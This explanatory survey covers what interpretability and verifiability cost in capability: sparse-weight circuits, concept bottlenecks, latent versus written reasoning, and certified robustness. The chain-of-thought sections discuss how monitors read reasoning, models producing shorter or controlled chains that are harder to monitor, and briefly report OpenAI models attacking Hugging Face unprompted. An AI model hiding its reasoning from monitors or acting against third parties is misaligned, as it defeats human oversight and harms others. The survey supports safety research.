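Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are now 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. If the optimiser changes them to 0.8, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the procedure keeps the two largest, 0.8 and 0.4, so a new connection replaces an old one. Training can choose which connections exist but not how many. Gao and colleagues usually started with a dense network and tightened the limit over the first half of training. They exempted one part, a table that predicts each token from the one before it, which is easy to understand and leaves the sparse weights available for other computations.

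This is a hard restriction on form, because every finished network has the permitted number of connections. But the rule guarantees only that the networks are sparse, so experiments are needed to test whether they are also readable.

### Smaller circuits for simple tasks

The models learned from Python code, and Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow the variable's name.

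For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, which they call a circuit. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and required an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, which shows that the model was using the circuit.

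A person may still be unable to understand a small circuit. Gao and colleagues spent about a day working through each of three circuits by hand, and they chose ones that looked simple.

The simplest closes a quotation mark. Python strings can open with a single or a double mark, and the closing mark must match. The circuit relies on an *attention head*, the part of a transformer that brings information forward from earlier tokens. A head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and where they match well it copies forward a *value*. The circuit works like this:

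1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first of these neurons as its key, so it picks out the opening mark.
3. The head uses the other neuron as its value. It copies forward a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one, and the model closes the string accordingly.

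The whole circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of what they could affect is not used in this task. The researchers hope that such a circuit could be found without knowing the task in advance, but that looks harder for the other circuits. In the one that counts brackets, the main channels have 283 connections and some minor components have another 1,217.

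Understanding the bracket circuit made it possible to predict one of the model's errors. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. When Gao and colleagues tried long lists, the complete model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability, which nobody had been able to read in this way, made it too.

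### Why the sparse models need so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Even at the low end, a company planning a $100 million training run would have to spend $10 billion to train a comparable sparse model.

Much of this extra compute may go to multiplying by zero. If a chip multiplies by every weight and only one in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9 percent of those multiplications have no effect on the result. The compute multiplier could then be very large even if each nonzero weight were as useful as a weight in a dense model.

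Skipping the zeros is difficult because chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its Tensor Cores, which multiply such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Gao and colleagues found that the slower circuits are the better choice when fewer than 1 percent of weights are nonzero, but using them recovers only part of the lost speed. To decide which weights to keep, the training procedure also has to work out an adjustment for every weight, including the many that it will set back to zero.

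A purpose-built chip would help, but the wiring needed to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, and that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible. They still expect considerable improvements from better software and training methods. For example, many neurons in their models currently do nothing.

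It is unclear whether the compute multiplier grows or shrinks in larger models, because the researchers didn't fit a scaling law to it. At a fixed total size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When the researchers enlarged the network and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved, presumably because training had more possible connections to choose from. That is encouraging, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but also tended to make the circuits larger.

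### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model could still be useful as a guide to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* between them before each main step of the computation. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps, one translating the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's and the other translating them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

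The researchers then tested whether a change in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense one. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to indicate a single one. When they carried this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe both experiments, which used models with only four layers, as preliminary.

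Bridges avoid most of the capability loss because the dense model is still the one in use. But they leave its hypothesis class unchanged, so the sparse model is an explanation added afterwards. Rudin's objection to such explanations applies, because the explanation can be wrong wherever the two models differ. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They also propose building readable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) to learn what patterns to look for in stronger models.

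### Can people understand single weights?

Circuits explain what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write rules that describe them. A rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a letter".

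To score a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned. They then repeated the measurement with the weight on only where the rule didn't apply. If 90 percent returns in the first case and 15 percent in the second, the score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, which is 0.85. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test required a reliably high average score on ten new samples of text.

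| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled. The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of understandable weights about sixfold, but more than four in five nonzero weights in both sparse models still failed the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The test is also fairly lenient in one respect, since a rule has to identify when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

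### Routing predictions through labelled concepts

Guide Labs instead used a concept bottleneck. Earlier ones were mostly in classifiers and had short lists of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 33,732 labelled concepts in the language model Steerling-8B. The concepts range from broad subjects to specific ones such as Mediterranean cuisine, and some describe style, such as a formal tone. An automated system drew up the list from millions of documents and then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text.

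The bottleneck comes after the transformer's last layer. At that point an ordinary model has a list of numbers, h, that it converts directly into a score for every possible next token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

- k, a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts
- u, a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself
- ε, a residual containing whatever is left over

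The scores depend linearly on the sum of these parts, so each concept's contribution to each score can be calculated exactly. Suppose the word "ballot" gets a score of 5.0. Labelled concepts such as "state elections" might contribute 3.0 of this, unlabelled concepts 1.2 and the residual 0.8.

However, the residual ε is defined as h − k − u, so k + u + ε always equals h. In the finished model, the bottleneck outputs exactly what it receives, so the transformer can still compute any function it could compute without the bottleneck. Steerling-8B therefore has no hard restriction of the kind a guarantee would need. Instead, training pushes it to use the concepts, including by penalising it for mislabelling text and by randomly removing the residual.

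Madsen and colleagues did test something closer to a hard restriction. In a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, they removed the residual, so that every prediction had to go through the labelled and unlabelled concepts. The loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the model scored about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the residual. Guessing would score 25 percent. They kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how the drop in performance would compound in larger models.

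Some of that damage may come from the design, which stores the unlabelled concepts in a compressed form that makes the residual more important. But the stricter model still had three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one, and a model that could use only labelled concepts would probably lose more.

### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

The most discussed claim concerns scaling. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary models, which predict text from left to right, and diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens within a block in any order. They trained both kinds with and without the concept bottleneck. At each of four compute budgets, they tried several model sizes, estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget, and fitted a curve to the results.

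Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the technical report, describes the scaling curves for readable and opaque models as having the same slope, separated by a fixed offset. However, the fitted scaling exponents in the technical report differ.

| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.060 | 0.070 |
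| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues don't take the left-to-right exponents literally. Taken that way, the exponents imply that the compute multiplier for the concept model roughly halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, so the readable model would eventually need less compute than the opaque one. They explain that the list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the bottleneck takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The small concept models do badly because so much of their capacity goes to the list, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

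The explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim of a fixed offset. If the shrinking overhead distorts the slopes, the slopes can't show whether some other part of the penalty is growing. Madsen and colleagues describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets used to fit the curves span a factor of only 17 for the plain models and 31 for the concept models.

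Steerling-8B tests the curves at a larger scale, because its training used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Extended to that scale, the simple curve predicts a loss of about 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72, as one would expect if the slope from the small models was too steep. A more flexible curve, which includes a floor, predicted 2.61. Guide Labs presents its error of 0.11 as evidence that developers can plan readable models in advance.

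An error of 0.11 is less impressive in terms of compute. On the slope fitted to the plain diffusion models, reducing the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 2.2 times as much compute, and it would take more if the curve flattens. The flexible curve was also poorly pinned down, since the 90 percent range for its floor ran from about 0.1 to 2.5. (Steerling-8B had a different mix of training text from the small models, so none of the predictions could be exact.)

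More importantly, this check compares one concept model with other concept models, so it can't show how much the bottleneck reduces capability at that size. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues would have needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model without the bottleneck on the same text. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so it is understandable that they didn't train a second model, but the offset at this scale remains unmeasured.

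### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models from other developers rather than with a matched model. The table gives average scores before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. The two averages cover different sets of tests.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average before tuning | Average after tuning |
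|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of these models on average and beats those with comparable budgets. The first claim is roughly right before instruction tuning, when the other models average 57.8. After tuning they average 45.4, and Steerling-8B is 26 percent behind. The second claim holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not for LLaDA, which had about the same budget as those two and scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also the model in the table most similar to Steerling-8B, because both are diffusion models of the same size.

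The concept bottleneck is not the only reason for the gap. Madsen and colleagues report that they hid too many tokens late in pretraining, which hurt performance on tests of knowledge, and that they included too little mathematics and code. Training on another 150 billion tokens repaired some of this, raising the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 30 to 46 percent, but LLaDA scored 66. The models differ so much in data and training that the comparison can't show whether the bottleneck reduces capability substantially or hardly at all. The results do show that a model with this kind of bottleneck can be moderately capable, which nobody had shown before with so many concepts.

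### Do the labels match what drives the output?

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88 percent of the model's scores before instruction tuning, and that this share rose with scale in their smaller models. The share combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so a high figure doesn't mean that people can read most of what determines a prediction. In the "ballot" example, the share would be 84 percent, and it would stay the same if the labelled concepts contributed 0.2 and the unlabelled ones 4.0.

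The labelled part may also be misleading because of *concept leakage*, in which the number for one concept carries information about something else. Training can cause this because it rewards good predictions. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum would still be exact, and changing the concept would still have the calculated effect, but the label would be incomplete. To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's concept values with the correct labels during pretraining. They phased this out later because no correct labels are available when people use the model.

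Their evidence that the labels are accurate is moderately good. For a sample of concepts, a language model rated how well each concept's favoured tokens fit its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. They also tested whether the concepts have any effect, by adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state as it wrote. Before any special training for this, a judge rated the presence of the chosen concept at 1.07 out of 2, compared with 0.03 when they added nothing. However, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active in the bottleneck at any strength the researchers tried.

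This experiment partly addresses a worry in the forum post *Steerling-8B*, written about an earlier release, that training a model to match labels could make it look readable while the labelled concepts had no influence on its decisions. Many of the concepts clearly can influence the text when someone amplifies them, but this doesn't establish that they are the reason for the model's output without amplification.

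Even perfect labels would explain only the last step, where the model turns its final internal state into scores for tokens. The 32 layers that produce that state would remain as opaque as before, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. This is a serious gap for safety, because a model could plan or deceive in those layers while the bottleneck might show only the topic of the resulting sentence. Gao and colleagues' restriction applies throughout the network, which is one reason it reduces capability so much more.

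Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers Steerling-8B through its own product. The measurements are still worth considering, and the technical report describes several failures. The company has released the model, so outsiders can check the labels, but checking the scaling claim would require new training runs.

### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Whether either design is worth the lost capability depends on how hard ordinary models are to read. Two findings from late 2026 suggest that researchers had overestimated the difficulty. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since the two can mean different things, as they do in the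 neuron for the type of quotation mark. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If these findings hold for frontier models, dense networks already have some of the readability that sparse training was meant to provide, with no loss of capability. A hundredfold increase in compute would then be hard to justify for cleaner neurons alone.

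The connections between neurons would still be easier to understand in sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found almost no understandable individual weights in dense models, which is compatible with Cammarata's estimate because a neuron can have a clear function even when thousands of small weights jointly produce it. Someone who knows what every neuron responds to may still be unable to follow how the neurons combine to reach a decision. The 16-fold difference in circuit size measures this difficulty, though so far only for simple choices in Python code.

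Neither design guarantees that people will be able to understand the trained model. Gao and colleagues' method fixes the number of connections, and the Guide Labs bottleneck ensures only that the contributions add up. Researchers still have to inspect the model to see whether it is readable, as they would with an ordinary one. A guarantee could be another reason for a developer to accept some loss of capability, since neurons that happen to be readable after one training run could become less so after another.

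## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning in words?

Gao and colleagues tried to make a model's weights readable and estimated that this takes at least 100 times as much compute. Requiring a model to write down intermediate results as it works is a much weaker restriction, since it leaves the layers opaque. Leading models already do this by producing a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through the problem before answering. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The alternative is *latent reasoning*, in which a model passes internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words.

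### How much fits through a token

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out while producing one token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the notes a person jots down while solving a hard maths problem. The model does one step, writes down the result and uses it as input for the next.

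A token can't hold much information. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the top layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, but only the chosen token goes back to the bottom layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,950 tokens.

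Both figures are upper limits, and usable capacity is much lower. Text is partly predictable, so if a model's uncertainty about the next token averages 2 nats, each token adds only about 2.9 bits. The vector's numbers tend to vary together, their last digits are mostly rounding noise, and the network can use only the distinctions it learned to use in training. The vector also contains no new facts about the problem, because anyone with the weights and the text so far could recompute it. Passing it on saves the model from redoing work or describing it in words.

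A transformer passes information to later steps through the tokens it writes and through the stored results of what each layer computed for earlier tokens. But each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. In a 32-layer model, a result that first appears at layer 30 is available only to layers 31 and 32 in later steps. To put that result through the whole network again, the model has to write it out as tokens.

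Feeding the top layer's vector back to the bottom layer removes this limit but doesn't allow a longer chain of computation. A 32-layer model generating 1,000 tokens can perform up to 32,000 layer computations in sequence with or without the vector, because the written token already connects each step to the next. Any theoretical advantage of this design must therefore come from how much information each step passes on.

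### Replacing the words with vectors

Coconut, an early method from Hao and colleagues, replaces the whole written chain of reasoning. After processing the question, the model feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input, repeats this several times, and then answers in ordinary text.

Training a model to reason in words is easier than training it to reason in latent vectors, so written reasoning has a practical advantage apart from safety. When a model learns from written reasoning, the training text supplies every token in advance, so the model can process all the positions at once. Latent vectors don't exist until the model produces them. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) points out that each one requires another full pass through the network, and that training directly checks only the text after the vectors.

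Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning in versions of the same billion-parameter language model. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ECQA, a test of common-sense knowledge.

| How the model reasons | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |
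| Latent steps (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent steps, each trained to match a written one (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |

In maths, the latent methods achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that written steps gave, with fewer steps. On ECQA they beat written reasoning, but answering immediately did better than both, so the result isn't evidence that latent reasoning helped. Both latent methods also learned by imitating written reasoning, so they still depended on text during training.

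### Running the same layers again

A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. This gives it more computation per token without more parameters. But running a layer again takes as much compute as adding a new one, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary model that has more layers.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made that comparison with 116 training runs. Every model ran 20 layers per token, but the looped models had fewer distinct layers and repeated the middle ones two, four or eight times. The researchers fitted a scaling law in which a block repeated r times is worth r^φ distinct blocks, and found φ = 0.46. A block repeated four times is then worth about 1.9 distinct blocks but takes the compute of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary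 one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The looped model therefore needed about 1.7 times as much training compute as the ordinary model it matched.

Across the six compute budgets, models with four repeats had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than ordinary models. The gap was 0.061 nats in a test with about 20 times the largest budget, so scale wasn't closing it. Better connections between the loops raised φ to 0.65, which makes running a block four times worth about 2.5 separate blocks.

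Other comparisons are more favourable to looped models. *SMELT* (2026) tested loops in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. At 200 million parameters and matched compute, the best looped model, which ran half of its 12 layers twice, beat the best ordinary model on all three reported measures. The type of task matters too. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a finding that, at equal depth, looped models do about as well as ordinary ones on reasoning but much worse on memorisation.

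A looped model that runs 20 layers per token has no more room for unwritten reasoning than an ordinary 20-layer model. Looping weakens the role of text only if developers use it to run more layers per token than they otherwise would. The evidence at equal compute is mixed on whether this is worth doing, though looping also saves memory.

### Keeping the words and adding the vector

The strongest result for latent reasoning comes from a design in which the model still writes text. Wang and colleagues combine each chosen token with the previous top-layer vector and feed the result back into the model. This adds less than 1 percent to the computation per generated token.

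To limit the compute needed, about the first three quarters of the run is ordinary training. After that, most batches go through the network twice, with the vectors from the first pass shifted forward one position and added to the inputs of the second. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training. Giving 3 percent of the batches a third pass fixed this.

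With a billion parameters and up to 400 billion training tokens, these models matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. When they also read the prompt two or three times, they matched models trained on twice as much. On some maths and coding tasks, they approached models trained on up to five times as much.

The saving in compute is smaller, because the extra passes also use compute. In the schedule that Wang and colleagues describe, 75 percent of batches get one pass, 22 percent get two and 3 percent get three, an average of 1.28. If every pass takes the same compute, matching a model trained on 1.5 times the text reduces training compute by a factor of about 1.2.

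The efficiency lost by keeping reasoning in text alone looks modest at this size, and far smaller than the estimate for sparse weights. But this is one design at one model size, so it doesn't show whether the gap grows with scale. The models that used vectors also often wrote shorter chains of thought, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the vectors.

### What the written record provides

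A written chain of thought lets a person or another model look for a bad plan without knowing how the network works internally. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade the written reasoning of five models on hard problems the models had solved. It gave one score for whether a person could follow the text and another for whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Every score was between 95 and 100 percent. The test didn't cover models that were trying to hide something.

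The written record of models' reasoning has also been useful after a real incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

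Monitoring would still be possible with latent reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint in the question, such as a user's guess at the answer. The most consistent method, a small classifier that took the model's internal numbers as input, worked for both written and latent reasoning. However, the researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples of this one behaviour, in models they had fine-tuned to show it. A developer who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can't build such a classifier, but can still read written reasoning.

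### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the term *monitorability tax* for what a developer gives up by choosing a system that is easier to monitor. The researchers pretrained models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 100, then trained them all to reason on the same maths, science and coding tasks. They ran each model with different amounts of written reasoning and measured how well a monitor could infer facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated.

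At equal capability, a small model that reasons at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasons briefly, because the large model can do more of its computation inside each step, where the monitor can't read it. A developer who has a large model that reasons briefly, and who can use more compute per answer, could let that model reason for longer or switch to a smaller model that reasons for much longer still. According to OpenAI, switching gives up a little capability for much better monitoring.

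The study gives no single figure for the tax. It used one training run per model, tested capability on tasks similar to those in training, and left out the extra time users would wait. More importantly, every model in it reasoned in text. The tax is therefore what developers give up to make written reasoning more informative, and the study can't show what they would gain by abandoning text. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring that gain.

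### Reasoning between the words

Reasoning in text restricts only what a model passes from the top of the network back to the bottom between steps. The computation inside each step is unrestricted and becomes more powerful as models improve, so the chain of thought can come to contain less of the reasoning even if developers leave it unchanged.

This seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can do far more without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task the model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures task length by how long the task takes a person, and finds that the length at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to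 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, and a stricter choice of benchmarks gave 9 minutes.

Astra's written reasoning was also less useful to monitors than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needs, and some chains were empty. The gap mostly closed with longer chains, though Astra remained harder to monitor in two test environments. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, which makes the text less trustworthy. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that require a long chain of thought should still leave readable evidence there.

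### Do leading models still reason in text?

As of mid-October 2026, frontier models reasoned in words, as far as outsiders could tell. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed, and reports that nobody has confirmed a frontier model that uses latent reasoning.

Astra is the unclear case. Kahn describes a report in *The Information* that part of the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, but Davies and Bearman note that the company hasn't categorically confirmed the report. Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent for other developers. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of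 thought. If so, a ban on looping wouldn't have prevented that increase in control.

According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its chain of thought is still legible and informative. They add that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

None of these statements is a promise to keep reasoning in text. OpenAI comes closest in its *Safety overview* (2026), which describes preserving chain-of-thought monitoring as "a core goal of the research program". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls such monitoring its "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. The company has tried to avoid training on the content of the reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there.

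Pachocki also writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do need to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without it.

In the system card, OpenAI commits to keeping its models monitorable, though not necessarily through the chain of thought. It could instead use classifiers that work from a model's internal numbers, or train models to confess. Without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify.

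## What does a provable limit on a network's sensitivity cost?

A Lipschitz bound limits how sensitive a network is to changes in its input, so engineers can prove that small alterations to an image won't change a classifier's answer. Sparse weights and written reasoning can make a model easier to check, but neither guarantees how it will behave. Researchers have built and measured classifiers with Lipschitz bounds for about ten years, so the effect of this restriction on accuracy is unusually well documented.

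Ordinary classifiers are very sensitive to small changes in their input. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network that labelled 93 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. When an attack program altered each photograph slightly, the network's accuracy fell to 0.3 percent.

### From a bound to a certificate

A classifier gives every class a score and chooses the class with the highest. The *margin* is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network has Lipschitz bound L, a change of size d to the image changes the list of scores by at most L·d, measured in the same way.

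The winner loses the most ground to a rival when its own score falls by some amount a and the rival's rises by a. The lead then shrinks by 2a, while the list of scores moves by √(a² + a²) = √2·a. So the lead never shrinks by more than √2 times the distance the scores move, which is at most √2·L·d. The prediction can't change as long as this is less than the margin, that is, as long as

d < margin / (√2·L).

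This radius is the image's *certificate*. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, it is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. The standard test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. That requires a margin of about 0.20, so this image passes.

The test radius is small. A change of that size could move a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certificate at least as large as the test radius.

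A large margin proves nothing unless L is known and small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe an ordinary network whose margin on one photograph was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

### Building the bound into the layers

A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each of 50 layers could stretch a difference by 10 percent, the bound would be 1.1^50, or about 117, and the same margin would give a certificate 117 times smaller than with L = 1. Designers therefore usually limit each layer's constant to 1.

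For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so their constant is exactly 1. Preserving length helps because differences that shrink at every layer leave small margins at the end. ReLU units also have a constant of 1, but they erase the difference between inputs such as −1 and −3 by turning both into 0. Many designs instead sort pairs of numbers in the vector, which preserves its length.

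An early method added a penalty to the loss for matrices that weren't orthogonal. The penalty brought the matrices close to orthogonal but didn't guarantee the bound. Later methods compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always produces a permitted matrix. The formula has to run at every training step, and the extra computation helped keep the networks small.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed most of the extra computation needed to keep a network's matrices orthogonal. Its training procedure multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every step, which keeps the matrix orthogonal. Calculating the rotation exactly is slow, so the procedure uses the first few terms of a series, which are nearly exact for small steps. After each pass through the data, it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to stop errors from building up.

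LipNeXt also has no convolutions. It combines information from different parts of an image by shifting some of its internal channels one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly reverse its sign.

With these changes, a network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for the previous best design, BRONet, which had 86 million parameters.

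### How accurate are the restricted networks?

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRONet. The table compares it with LipNeXt at the standard radius. Some versions were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Training data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
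| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet and generated images | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

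On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when both are trained on the same images, but only half a point higher when generated images are added to BRONet's training data. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. The improvement is larger at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for LiResNet, an older design.

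Hu and colleagues didn't train an unrestricted network for comparison, so the remaining gap is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt is about as accurate as Chiron and colleagues' standard network, but that network was far smaller and trained without generated images, and stronger unrestricted networks do better. On ImageNet, the leading convolutional networks and transformers of 2023 scored about 90 percent, 33 points more than LipNeXt. They were pre-trained on billions of extra images, so some of that difference comes from data.

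### Does the gap narrow with size?

Earlier Lipschitz networks soon stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt hasn't yet. Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with a radius of 1. Widening the layers to increase the network from about 64 million parameters to a billion raised accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Each fourfold increase in size helped about as much as the one before. Adding layers beyond 32 helped much less.

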